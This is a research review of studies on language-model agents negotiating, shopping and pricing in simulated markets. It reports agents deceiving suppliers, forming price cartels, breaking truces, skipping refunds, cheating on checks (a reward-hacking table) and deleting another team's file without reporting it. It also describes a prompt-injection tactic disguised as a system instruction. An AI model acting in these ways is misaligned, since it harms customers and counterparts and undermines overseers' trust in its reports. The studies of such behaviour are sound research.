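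Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap is more than twice the estimated buyer effect, probably because the two averages cover different items. The estimates in the table may also be somewhat too high because the agents chose their own deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained better.

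If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the seller's gain and the buyer's saving almost cancel out, with an estimated price rise of only 23 cents. Each person still has a reason to switch whatever the others do, so everyone could end up paying for a better model and trading at much the same prices as before. The extra deals could be a net benefit, unless Opus agents took them from Haiku agents.

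The participants did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. This average is a crude measure because opposite kinds of unfairness cancel out. The participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance.

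Participants could see all four sets of results when they made this choice, but each took part in only about five deals in the real market, so a gap of $2.50 a deal comes to about $13. People could easily overlook that difference when comparing different collections of goods, especially if they cared more about what they got than what it cost. One agent bought a participant a snowboard identical to one the participant already owned.

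### Tone and numbers in the prompt

Some participants asked for a friendly agent, while others told theirs to bargain hard. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of selling an item or on the price buyers paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant.

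This part of the experiment was not randomised. Claude read the interviews and judged who had asked for aggression, and those people may have differed from the rest in other ways. Anthropic also notes some tension between its result and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did.

Liang and Xu's results seem to contradict Anthropic's more directly. In their 9,840 negotiations between language models, a number in the prompt had far more influence than the model's strength on who gained.

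The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. The two agents exchange messages and offers, each specifying a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. If they fail to agree, neither earns anything.

The prompt also gives each agent a discount factor, which represents its patience. Profit counts in full if the agents agree in the first round, and is multiplied by the factor for each further round. A profit of $1,000 agreed in round three is worth $1,000 × 0.9² = $810 to an agent with a factor of 0.9, but only $1,000 × 0.4² = $160 to one with a factor of 0.4. Both agents know both factors, so the less patient agent knows that its rival can hold out longer.

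Buyers received 70.9% of the gains on average when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2% when the factors were reversed. The equilibrium shares are about 91% and 13%. The more patient side got the larger share in both cases, as the equilibrium predicts, but the splits were much closer to even.

The experimental conditions explained only 15.4% of the variation in buyers' shares. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation (about 14% of the total) and the model's strength for 8%.

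Those percentages also come from negotiations in which each model faced a copy of itself, so neither side could benefit from being the stronger model. When Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, the results looked more like Project Deal's. GPT-5.2 kept 64.8% of the gains when selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept 47.7% when selling to GPT-5.2. Patience still mattered more than the choice of model in these pairings, changing the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points compared with 17.

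The remaining disagreement probably arises because the two studies varied different parts of the prompt. "Negotiate hard" describes a manner, whereas a discount factor changes what the agent is trying to maximise. Liang and Xu also disclosed the discount factor to the other side. Its nearest equivalent in Project Deal was the asking price, and sellers who set higher asking prices did get more for their goods. Instructions may therefore matter mainly when they change an agent's targets or limits. Patience would also have explained less if Liang and Xu had varied the discount factor only between 0.8 and 0.9.

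A principal can gain by telling its agent that it is less patient than it is. When a buyer's true discount factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more on average if the prompt gave a lower factor.

Stronger models also produced larger total gains for the two sides to divide. The three strongest models achieved 98.9% of the possible gains and the three weakest 91.0%, before counting the cost of delay. The weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations, despite instructions not to. The strongest never did so against copies of themselves. Upgrading a weak model can therefore prevent losses as well as shift gains between the two sides.

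When the models came from different companies, a model's strength poorly predicted how much it would gain. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the study, kept only 27.3% of the gains when selling to its OpenAI and Google counterparts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9% in the same role. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so it could not have revealed such differences.

Liang and Xu also tested how much words mattered by letting the agents exchange only numbers. The share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell slightly, from 98.9% to 96.4%. The division of the gains did not detectably change for five of the nine models. GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while the division shifted in the sellers' favour for two Gemini models.

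### Getting a deal and getting a good price

Words seemed to matter more in a tournament that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led in February 2025. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025) modelled it on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments for programs playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but entrants wrote instructions for a language model instead of code. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, created 451 agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. The version published in 2026 reports slightly more participants and negotiations.

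The teams could practise on the sale of a used lamp, and they received feedback from a preliminary round before revising their prompts. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The chair negotiation was only about price. The contracts had several terms, so both sides could gain by conceding the terms that mattered less to them. The organisers scored how much value an agent claimed, how much value the two sides created together, how the other agent rated the experience, and how few turns the negotiation took.

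Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt for warmth and for dominance. Warm agents did better overall, and claimed more value for themselves, because they reached more deals. In negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold agents, while dominant agents earned more.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a ruthless agent earns 60 points per deal but reaches a deal only half the time, while a warm agent earns 45 points per deal and reaches one 90% of the time. The ruthless agent averages 30 points per negotiation and the warm agent 40.5.

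MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, whose prompt called for ruthless tactics. Other agents routinely walked away from it. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, was instructed to build rapport, then use everything it learned to get the best terms. It did well at reaching deals and claiming value.

The link with warmth is a correlation. Entrants chose their own wording, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. The link also depends on rivals being able to walk away. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, suggests that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives.

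The overall winner, NegoMate, owed much of its success to preparation. Before bargaining, its prompt made the model reason step by step about its objectives, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. The same agent apparently earned the most points in the contract negotiations. It also hid its reasoning from the other side, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest rating.

Without such prompts, some language models make large concessions. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind, compared 216 people with two language models and with Bayesian agents, which are programs that update their estimates of what rivals want whenever a rival accepts or refuses an offer. Groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns, without sending messages. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone,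 but each player had private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours.

Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If the first player swaps one blue chip for one green, it gains 30 cents and the other player gains 40. If it gives two blue chips for one green, it gains only 10 cents, while the other gains $1.30. The second trade doubles the combined gain, but nearly all of it goes to the other player.

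In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62% of the largest possible combined gain, compared with 59% for groups of people. People mostly offered about as many chips as they requested, while the language models often offered more than they requested, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, yet they achieved 74% to 80% across the three versions of the game, compared with 42% to 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

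Each type of player faced only its own type, which probably inflated the Bayesian agents' results. They assumed that a rival would accept any immediately profitable trade, which was true because their rivals were copies of them. GPT-4o's generosity might also have hurt its results against tougher opponents.

Both language models in the chip game date from May 2024. Newer language model agents negotiate better than trained Yale MBAs, according to *PieArena: Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs*.

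### Choosing among many sellers

An agent that shops for its principal also has to decide which sellers to approach and when to stop looking. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, tested this in a simulated market. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, which were either restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents could search, ask questions and pay, and the businesses' agents could reply and propose an order at a stated price.

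A customer valued a complete order at twice its average price, but only if the business also met requirements such as parking. Suppose the order costs $12 on average. If the customer pays $10 at a restaurant with parking, the customer gains $24 − $10 = $14. If the restaurant turns out to have no parking, the customer loses the $10.

When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the largest total benefit possible. With an ordinary keyword search, the agents had to find suitable businesses themselves and did worse. The stronger models still beat a simple rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking for parking or other requirements.

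Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but wider exploration did not generally produce better choices. The researchers suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the text the model works from and lead to poor early proposals, which the model then accepts.

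All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10-to-30-fold advantage for answering first. The gap was smallest when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage.

Customers lose nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so the harm depends on how often a better one arrives later. But the bias rewards businesses for answering quickly rather than charging less, much as IBM's simulated markets rewarded the pricebots that changed their prices most often. Bansal and colleagues' agents did not learn from past deals, so the experiment could not show whether businesses would start competing to answer fastest.

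A marketplace might reduce the bias by collecting proposals for a short time and delivering them together. Bansal and colleagues did not test this, but they varied the order of identical businesses in a list of search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among the three positions, so these models can consider several options presented together.

### Instructions hidden in messages

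Inject+Voss, one of the most successful agents at claiming value in the MIT-led competition, used prompt injection. It sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from the counterpart's opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. If the counterpart later proposed anything worse than the offers it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "how am I supposed to do that?"

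Inject+Voss exploited a weakness in its rival's language model, whereas agents in the 2003 supply chain game exploited a loophole in the market rules. Like Kaplan's program, it profited from its rivals' behaviour. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12% of agents, which lowered its overall ranking. A principal who wants only a low price in a one-off deal would have little reason to care about such ratings.

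The tactic works better against some models than others. Bansal and colleagues added manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions, including invented awards, warnings about food poisoning at competitors and commands disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to commands that claimed an emergency. Disguised commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business.

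The researchers wrote these texts themselves, so the test measures how buyers' agents respond to false claims, not whether sellers' agents would invent them. The test also used different commands from those of Inject+Voss. Still, the differences between models suggest that a tactic that worked well in February 2025 could fail once most rivals run on more resistant models.

### Results with newer models

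The newest models in these experiments, such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. Earlier findings differ on how much a better model helps. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports very large differences in skill between agents, and Project Deal's results suggest the same. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four models with human negotiators, found that better models did not negotiate better. The models tended to start from extreme positions and stick to fixed targets, whatever their bargaining power.

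Differences in method may explain part of this disagreement. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites a replication of an earlier negotiation test in which the results depended on the model and the set-up, which makes separate studies hard to compare.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (November 2026) describes a tournament that puts language models in the same market as older kinds of program. Each of nine language models competes with the same three rivals: the tournament's weakest agent, its strongest hand-designed agent and its strongest agent trained by machine learning. The language models are openly available and have at most 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the tournament does not test the strongest models of late 2026. Each model must answer within 90 seconds, and one that repeatedly fails to forfeits that day's negotiation.

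## Collusion and deception among language model sellers

Agents that compete for the same customers every day, unlike the sellers' agents in the Microsoft-led marketplace, may learn that they all earn more if none of them cuts prices, and customers then pay more.

In explicit collusion, sellers communicate and agree on prices or on who serves which customers. In tacit collusion, they keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, typically because each expects its rivals to respond to a price cut by cutting their prices too. Parallel pricing means only that prices move together, which can happen without collusion, as when two cafés raise their prices because coffee beans have become more expensive.

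### Two sellers who meet every day

Suppose two sellers offer the same drink, and each chooses a high or low price every morning. The table shows their daily profits in dollars, with the first seller's profit listed first.

| | Second seller: high price | Second seller: low price |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller: high price** | 10, 10 | 0, 18 |
| **First seller: low price** | 18, 0 | 4, 4 |

If the sellers meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma, as the two share traders did, and both charge the low price.

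Now suppose they meet every day, and each charges the high price until the other cuts, then charges the low price from the next day on. A seller that cuts earns 18 that day and 4 a day afterwards. After two days it is still ahead, with 22 instead of the 20 it would have earned by keeping the high price, but after three days it has 26 instead of 30.

The threat works only if the sellers expect to keep meeting. If the market opens again the next day with probability δ, a seller that keeps its price high expects to earn 10 ÷ (1 − δ), and one that cuts expects 18 + 4δ ÷ (1 − δ). Keeping the price high is better when δ is above 4/7, or about 57%. With four sellers sharing the same total profits, each earns 5 at the high price and 2 at the low one, while a lone undercutter still earns 18. δ then has to exceed 13/16, or about 81%. If everyone knows which day is the last, nobody can punish a cut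 on that day, so every seller cuts. They then have no reason to keep the price high the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

Sellers who exchange messages fixing a price are colluding explicitly. Without such messages, an investigator can check whether either seller could have earned more that day by cutting its price. If neither could, the prices are competitive, however closely they move together. If either could, the sellers may be colluding tacitly or may have failed to find a better price.

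Researchers can test for tacit collusion in a simulation by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching how the other responds. A colluding seller should cut its price too, return to the high price later, and stop keeping its price high once it knows the game is about to end. Retaliation alone is weak evidence of collusion, because IBM's pricebots answered every price cut with another while competing fiercely.

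### A broker that copied its rival

Liefers, Hoogland and La Poutré, who designed the broker cwiBroker, openly hoped for tacit collusion in the 2013 Power TAC tournament, where their broker came second of seven. In *A Successful Broker Agent for Power TAC*, they reasoned that brokers would earn the most if all offered customers poor tariffs, but that one broker's refusal could start a price war. Because a refusal is more likely among many brokers, they wrote one strategy for games with two brokers and another for larger games.

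With one rival, cwiBroker opened with a low price that still covered its estimated costs. It undercut the rival's first two tariffs, then copied the rival's price, up or down, within fixed limits. The rival would therefore gain little by cutting its price, and if it raised its price, cwiBroker would soon do the same. The designers compared this with tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. A Power TAC game could also end at any hour after the first 1,320 simulated hours, so brokers had no known last hour in which they could undercut each other without retaliation.

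The clearest success for cwiBroker's copying was the game against INAOEBroker02. cwiBroker took only 47% of the market but made a much larger profit than any of the other five brokers, which each took at least 89% against the same opponent. Copying failed against two tougher rivals, AstonTAC and TacTex, which priced so low that cwiBroker had almost no customers. TacTex profited from this, while AstonTAC served nearly the whole market without making any money.

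cwiBroker's success against INAOEBroker02 is weak evidence of collusion. INAOEBroker02's tariffs were uncompetitive against everyone, and it lost about €70 million over its six two-broker games. It may have charged high prices because it priced badly, not because it feared retaliation. If so, cwiBroker was following a weak rival's price and did not need to threaten retaliation.

The number of brokers made a large difference to profits, as these averages, calculated from the tournament totals, show.

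| Brokers in the game | Games per broker | cwiBroker's average profit (€ million) | TacTex's average profit (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.25 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.16 | −0.18 |

If brokers shared a fixed profit, each would earn half as much with four brokers as with two. TacTex and cwiBroker each earned at most slightly more than a quarter as much, so competition must have reduced the total. But in two-broker games TacTex, which competed hard, did better than cwiBroker, so the table does not show that copying was the best strategy there.

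In the larger games, cwiBroker did not try to collude. It estimated how many customers it would have at various prices and chose the most profitable price, though it usually started too high and had to lower it. It still won all four games with seven brokers because it bought cheap energy early on the wholesale market and resold the surplus. Liefers and colleagues estimate that this saved it €836,000 compared with its rivals, more than its entire profit of €647,000 in those games.

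### Pricing agents that never exchanged a word

People designed cwiBroker to copy its rival. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) asked whether language models would keep prices high without being given such a strategy. Earlier experiments had found that sellers using Q-learning, the trial-and-error method in IBM's later pricebots, could learn to keep prices high, but only after long and costly training, whereas a language model needs no training in the particular market.

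Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the previous 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote plans and insights for its next turn. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could not send messages, and nobody told them how demand worked or that the rival was a computer.

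For a product that costs $1 to make, the experiment's demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.47 and a monopoly price of about $1.92. Each seller earns roughly $22 a period when both charge the competitive price and $34 when both charge the monopoly price. Here too, a seller can gain by undercutting, since dropping to about $1.66 while its rival stayed at $1.92 would earn it about $41 in that period.

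The researchers tried two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The first added that it should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. In the last 50 periods, prices were above the competitive level under both prompts but substantially higher under the first, where the two sellers earned close to monopoly profits. When asked, agents given the first prompt consistently answered that lower prices sell more, so the prompts differed in emphasis rather than in the information available to the agents.

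To find out why the agents held back, Fish and colleagues searched their written plans. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then returned to early periods in all 42 runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let it set a price. The agent charged substantially more than it had originally. Across the runs, agents also tended to respond to a rival's low price with low prices for several periods, and to a high price with high ones.

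This is good evidence that fear of a price war can raise an agent's price. It is less clear how much of the original overpricing came from that fear, because fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned price wars, and the implanted sentence was the agent's only plan. Some prices under the first prompt were above the monopoly level, so both sellers would have earned more by lowering them. At least part of the overpricing was therefore bad pricing rather than successful collusion. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, to include any case where learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without people designing them to. Customers pay too much in either case, but a regulator would need different remedies for prices held up by the threat of a price war and prices set too high by mistake.

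The first results, from the winter of 2023–24, used GPT-4, which is long out of date. In the August 2026 version, the same team reports that the findings hold with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, as well as with random noise, unequal demand and different kinds of pricing agent on the two sides. The team also found similar behaviour in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. These checks make it unlikely that the result was a quirk of one old model, but they are not an independent replication because the original team ran them.

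*Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a 2024 experiment in which language model firms chose how much of several goods to sell. Although the firms could not communicate, they ended up specialising in different goods, which left each with less competition.

### Cartels among vending machines

Some language model sellers openly propose a cartel when they can message each other. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports that every model tested used a message channel to negotiate and enforce price floors in eight-round auctions, though the prompt did not suggest this.

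The most detailed record comes from the start-up Andon Labs, whose agents run simulated vending machines for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player test, which includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. An agent's score is the money it has left at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with one another. Customers there almost always choose the cheapest product.

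Claude Opus 4.6 recruited its three rivals, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World, a site that follows Anthropic's models. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that firm, and got a 40% discount. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* adds that the model avoided paying refunds.

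Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Opus 4.8, released in May, an improvement over Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, which had all colluded on prices and lied about refunds. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to that behaviour. The last two rows of the table come from a July round.

| Model | Dealings with rival sellers | Dealings with suppliers and customers |
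|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models; threatened a price war against a seller that broke ranks | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Proposed every cartel in five Arena runs | Invented a competing quote to bargain with a supplier |
| GPT-5.5 | Refused every proposal in those runs | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a price floor, then undercut it | Not reported |
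| Claude Opus 5 | Broke truces | Invented supplier bids and ignored refunds |

Five runs are very few, so Andon Labs also compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Part of the gap may exist because Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but the proportion of its emails that tried to coordinate was also more than twice as high.

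An agreement does not guarantee high prices. TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), reports that the three models in July's round were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. If customers buy 90 bottles a day, Sol would earn $19.50 a day from a third of the sales at $2.15, and $57.60 from all of them at $2.14. The two-seller table shows the same incentive to undercut, but here Sol first persuaded its rivals to set the high price. Sol deceived the other sellers, while its customers paid a cent less per bottle than the agreed minimum.

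In another run the agreement held. Opus 4.8 accepted a proposal, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and later noted that both partners had kept to the deal. A count of agreements is therefore a poor measure of the harm to customers without the prices they paid and how long those prices lasted.

Cartels also did not reliably help the models that formed them. Fable 5 proposed every agreement but finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A seller that stays out of a cartel can profit by undercutting the members' high prices. In the July round, TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Opus 5's record of about $11,182, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents alongside its broken truces and unpaid refunds, comes from the single-player test. Andon Labs estimates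 that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in that test, so models were already fixing prices while they were still far from running the business well.

Honesty did not rise or fall steadily from one Claude model to the next. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but was a poorer trader. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run paid more than $9,000 for a worthless membership. When it refused to join a cartel, it tended to cite the risk of punishment in its reasoning, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. An agent that holds back only because it might be caught could behave differently under weaker supervision.

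### Sellers who know what they are selling

Sellers can also profit at the buyer's expense without colluding when only they know the quality of their goods. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The platform fixed prices at $8 for goods advertised as high quality and $3 for the rest, so sellers could not collude on price. They chose only what quality to produce and what quality to advertise.

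Buyers learned the true quality after paying and could then give the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a second version of the market, sellers could also attach a warranty backed by a deposit, which was $8 for a high-quality claim. A buyer who had received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit per item ($) | Buyer's gain ($) |
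|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | 4 | 4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | 1 | 1 |
| Sells low quality as high | 6 | −4 |
| Sells low quality as high under warranty, and the buyer challenges | −2 | 3 |

If a buyer challenges a false warranted claim with probability *p*, the seller's expected profit is 6 − 8*p* dollars. This is less than the $4 profit from an honest sale when *p* is above 1/4. A cheated buyer gains $7 by challenging, so it has a strong incentive to do so.

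The researchers ran each version five times. The averages below are totals for a whole run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Low-quality items sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' profit ($) | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' gain ($) | 776 | 1,485 |

The share of falsely described items fell from about 13% to 3%, and both buyers and sellers were better off. But the warranties worked better than the incentives in this market can explain. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, with or without a warranty, so a seller that cared only about profit would have cheated without offering one and kept the full $6. GPT-4o sellers mostly didn't do this, which is encouraging, but a more calculating model might. Warranties would protect buyers much better if buyers refused goods advertised as high quality without one, as Lei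 and colleagues show in their theoretical analysis.

Because of the same excess of money, a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. The experiment therefore shows what happens when reputation has no financial effect, which is rarely true of a real shop. Reputation did help in one version of the experiment in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries (2026)*, where language models sold expert services. Experts whom customers could identify were less likely to overcharge or to provide too little treatment.

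Lei and colleagues also conclude that the sellers exploited weaknesses in the rating system, but most of the evidence comes from interviews during the game. All the sellers said they would switch to low quality if the current round were the last, and 63.4% said they would take a new identity to escape bad reviews. Each question offered only two answers, and many described an imaginary situation. The question about new identities stated that the seller had earned many bad reviews through fraud, whether or not it had. The answers show that GPT-4o recognises these opportunities when someone points them out. The sellers' own reasoning is better evidence. In the market without warranties, it involved deception more often in rounds eight to ten, as the end approached.

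Warranties were less effective when the researchers posted a message to the sellers about a price war. Sellers misdescribed 8.0 items per run with warranties and 9.8 without them, a difference well within the variation between runs. After a message about higher platform fees, the warranty market had no false sales.

### Whether the prompt is to blame

According to BusinessDay, the Vending-Bench prompt told models to "do whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance. Sellers in TruthMarketTwin were told that profit was their sole objective. One can object that such experiments measure obedience. The models may also have treated the market as a game, and bluffing at poker does not show that a person would defraud customers. Several models noted in their reasoning that the market was a simulation, including Fable 5, which considered skipping a refund because the customers weren't real.

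The objection is strongest against the Vending-Bench results, because a model could reasonably read "whatever it takes" as permission. But the models in an Arena run had the same task, and GPT-5.5 refused the cartels that Fable 5 proposed, so the prompt cannot explain that difference. The prompt also did not make Fable 5 willing to do anything, since it would not commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. In one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered a pricing agreement.

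In TruthMarketTwin, sellers told to care only about profit did not always cheat when it was profitable, and so passed up most of the profit available. If all ten had spent their whole budgets on cheating, they would have made $5,400 per run instead of $1,234. They may have been reluctant to cheat, or they may have believed the prompt's hint that good ratings could attract buyers.

Fish and colleagues' prompts are harder to dismiss because they asked only for long-run profit, which is what most firms want from a pricing tool. Their two versions confirm that wording matters. A firm could raise its prices through a phrase that looks harmless to a regulator, and might not even know the phrase had that effect. Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Department of Justice, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

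*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) found that instructions to be honest were a fragile protection against lying when language model merchants competed for sales. A penalty worked better: the platform lowered a merchant's reputation when complaints rose above a tolerated level, so that lying reduced its sales. Describing the same penalty in the prompt without applying it did not have the same effect, and the response to the real penalty varied between models.

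That experiment dealt with false claims about products, and price-fixing might respond differently. Andon Labs could test this by running the Arena twice with the same models, once with the current prompt and once with an added instruction to obey competition law, and comparing the prices customers pay.

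## Whether tournament results can predict the behaviour of language model agents

Andon Labs' vending-machine contests involve a few models at a time, and most TAC games had six or eight agents. Anyone who uses such results to predict how thousands of language model agents will trade relies on five premises:

1. The bad outcomes came from incentives in the market rules, not from quirks of the entrants.
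2. Language model agents, or the people who deploy them, find and use similar openings.
3. Profitable strategies spread among agents.
4. Market operators notice and correct the problem too slowly.
5. Scale makes the effects worse.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, harmful strategies will appear and spread in at least some markets. Premises 4 and 5 are about how long the harm lasts and how large it becomes, so predicting serious damage requires them too.

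### Incentives or quirks

Agents written separately by different teams ended up behaving alike. Most adopted high bidding in 2000 and early buying in 2003. Early buying fell in the later simulations as storage became more expensive, which would be expected if agents were responding to costs.

The tournament teams were playing for rank with imaginary money, so a team could gain by hurting a rival, and a heavy loss only lowered its place in the table. Competition for rank may have made the teams more aggressive, but the rush to order did not depend on it, because the Michigan team still found a rush when it calculated equilibria from profits alone. The German electricity companies had real money at stake, and they ran short for much the same reason as the Power TAC brokers. Real firms that fear large losses might still order less than the Michigan equilibria imply, because the calculation used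 average profits and ignored risk.

Some evidence also comes from language model agents. In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a simulated labour market called Diagon for 25 agents from five model families. In each round, every agent receives two tasks, such as writing code or querying data, and must hire another agent to do them. The others submit sealed bids with a price and a plan. The hiring agent picks one, inspects the finished work and pays between 50% and 100% of the agreed price. Every six rounds, the poorest agent leaves and the richest gets a copy, which inherits its model and skills but not its reputation.

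Agents in this market accumulated 3.2 times as much wealth as agents that did all their own tasks. This ratio may overstate the benefit of trade, because contractors received at least half the price no matter how poor their work was, while agents working alone earned according to the tested quality of theirs. About 42% of deals ended in a dispute, and the rate did not fall over time.

Liu and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. When agents could see which family a trading partner belonged to, the share of deals between families fell from 86% to 67%. With five agents in each family, choosing partners at random would give about 83%, so the agents favoured their own family only when they could identify it. Telling agents to be honest led to more disputes than telling them to be adversarial, apparently because honest agents objected to poor work.

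Changing the rules and instructions therefore changed the outcome even with the same models, although the researchers ran each variation only once. Behaviour also differed between model families. Some became mainly contractors and others mainly employers, and families whose reasoning mentioned punishment more tended to raise more unjustified disputes.

### Who finds the openings

Researchers now regularly measure reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to pass a check instead of doing the task as intended. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes rates from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

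| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The estimates are rough, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but that uncertainty can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

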